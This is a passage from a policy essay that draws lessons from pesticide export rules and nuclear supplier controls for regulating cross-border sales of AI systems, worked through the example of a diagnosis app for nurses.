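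The European Union asks importing countries for consent for many more chemicals than the convention covers. Its authorities handled 7,233 requests from 2020 to 2022 and got answers to 58%, according to the European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025). If the importing country has not replied after 60 days, the exporter can ask for a waiver, which lasts up to a year and requires evidence that certain conditions are met. Exporters made 1,328 such requests, more than twice as many as in the previous three years. Rich countries can also be short of officials. The EU's national authorities reported having between 0.05 and 3.25 full-time staff for this work.

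The convention does not stop pesticide exports to willing buyers. Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025) found that in 2024 EU companies planned to export 122,000 tonnes of pesticides that EU farmers are not allowed to use. That was 50% more than in 2018, and 58% was for low- and middle-income countries. The figures come from export notices, and companies may ship less than they announce.

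Much of the growth came from new European bans, which turned ordinary exports into exports of banned products, so the figures are not evidence of a race to the bottom. The EU raised the standard for its own farms and let its companies keep their foreign customers. Manufacturers argue that a European ban does not prove a product unsafe, since countries such as the United States and Japan allow many of these chemicals, and that importing countries should decide for themselves.

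That defence assumes that the importing country can control how farmers use the product, and that a ministry's informed consent can stand in for that of the workers who spray it. The German company Alzchem exports cyanamide, which makes vines bud earlier and which the EU banned from its farms in 2008. The company says its distributors train users and supply free protective equipment. South African vineyard workers told Unearthed that they had received no training, and one who did have protective clothing still got a rash.

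Even a clear refusal may not keep a product out. *Continuing large-scale global trade and illegal trade of highly hazardous chemicals* (2023) analysed 66,156 trade records for 46 listed chemicals, including industrial ones. Of the 64.5 million tonnes traded from 2004 to 2019, 27.5 million went to countries that had refused the chemicals, according to Empa's *Global regulations disregarded*. *Are International Environmental Policies Effective* (Nunez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2019) found, however, that when a rich exporting country ratified the convention, its trade in hazardous chemicals with poorer countries fell by about 7%.

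The list is incomplete because adding a chemical requires consensus. The parties agree that the weedkiller paraquat meets every criterion, but a few governments have kept it off the list for years (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). In 2023 a proposal to get around such vetoes narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

Some exporting countries have gone further than requiring the importing country's consent. France banned exports of such pesticides in 2022, but the law did not cover the undiluted chemicals, and the authorities approved about 5,400 tonnes of exports in 2024. Denmark's environment ministry says that companies also avoid national bans by shipping through another EU country. This supports the case for common rather than national conditions on AI exports, since a software company can move a sale to a foreign subsidiary more easily than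 a chemical company can reroute its shipments.

### The remedies applied to one AI sale

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a hosted app that suggests diagnoses to nurses. The foreign supplier updates the model every month. A local contractor offers an alternative built on an open-weight model it has downloaded and adapted. The table shows how well each remedy would work in this case.

| Remedy | First version of the hosted app | After an update | Downloaded model |
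|---|---|---|---|
| Common supplier conditions | Ministry gets a local trial and audit rights | Rights continue, but somebody must use them | Developer has no contract with the ministry |
| Borrowed inspection | Ministry relies on a shared inspectorate's tests | Results may no longer apply | Results hold only for an unmodified copy |
| Informed consent | Ministry learns of restrictions in the supplier state | Ministry may have accepted a different product | Nobody knows whom to notify |

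If suppliers agreed on common conditions, none of them could win the order by leaving out the audit clause. These conditions might be easier to maintain than the nuclear ones, because a health ministry has good reason to want an audit clause. Brazil, by contrast, wanted the technology that the nuclear suppliers were trying to withhold. A police force that plans to watch protesters would behave more like Brazil, and would look for a supplier outside the group or hire the contractor with the downloaded model.

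In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version for AI. An international body would certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards on their AI firms. Participating countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and not sell those countries specialised AI chips. This would put pressure on supplier states that regulate their firms badly. It would help the ministry less, because a well-regulated company can still sell an app that works badly on local patients. A country could also lose access to chips because its government cannot afford to meet the certification requirements.

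OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Ian Stewart, the historian of the suppliers' group, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might not be the best model for AI. One difficulty is that an inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

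When a state relies on another body's inspections, those inspections have trouble keeping up with product updates. WHO's fast procedure for diagnostic tests requires a "fundamentally unchanged" product, with the same version, design and factory, according to *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*. WHO also reviews changes to approved products, but its *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* gives a median response time of 94 days in one period for a major change in an active ingredient.

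If a review takes r days and the supplier updates the app every u days, the ministry is using a version that has passed review (u − r)/u of the time. With a 90-day review, that is about 75% of the time for one update a year and about half for two. With monthly updates, the ministry never uses a version that has passed. The supplier could keep the old version running until the review ends, but then a fix for a dangerous fault would also wait three months.

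Sharing a test would be faster than relying on someone else's verdict. A shared inspectorate could keep a secret set of cases, some from the ministry's own patients, and run every new version on them within a day. Even the short 40-question test described earlier might do, but it wrongly rejects a safe system about 5% of the time. Over twelve monthly updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%, so a failed test should be followed by a larger one before the ministry switches anything off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a related method for AI in medical devices, in which a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them.

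Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator of this general kind in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warn that medicine's approval process would suit the most advanced models poorly if regulators simply copied it. They argue that the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and several firms may build and use one system together. These objections are weaker for the nurses' app than for a general model, because the ministry knows what the app is for and can count wrong diagnoses.

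An inspectorate could publish the fingerprint of each open-weight model it had tested, which would let the ministry verify an unmodified copy. The contractor has adapted its copy, so the fingerprint will differ and the ministry needs a new test. Somebody also has to pay for the inspectorate's original test. A drug company pays for prequalification because it wants to enter tenders, but the developer of a free model may have no such reason to pay and may not even know that the ministry exists.

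No one seems to have proposed an informed-consent scheme for AI in comparable detail. Trying one would take little effort. The supplier state would have to tell the ministry before the sale if its own regulator had refused to approve the app or had allowed only doctors to use it. This works only if the supplier state has restricted something, and few countries have AI rules as extensive as their pesticide rules. The European Union would have the most to report, because of the bans in its AI Act.

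The pesticide trade suggests that such a scheme should not treat silence as agreement. If ministries answered 58% of notices, as importing countries did for the EU, treating silence as agreement would let the other 42% of sales go ahead without anyone having decided. If silence meant refusal, the supplier would have a reason to find the right official and get an answer. This would disadvantage ministries that want a useful product but have nobody to deal with the paperwork.

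Countries would also have to consent to a use of an AI system rather than to one version of it. The EU treats a country's consent to a pesticide as valid for three years, during which the nurses' app would be updated 36 times. A ministry could agree to an app that advises nurses and require a new notice if the supplier wanted it to prescribe drugs without a nurse. There is no sale to delay when a model is downloaded, but supplier states could publish their restrictions in one register, which the ministry could search before hiring the contractor.
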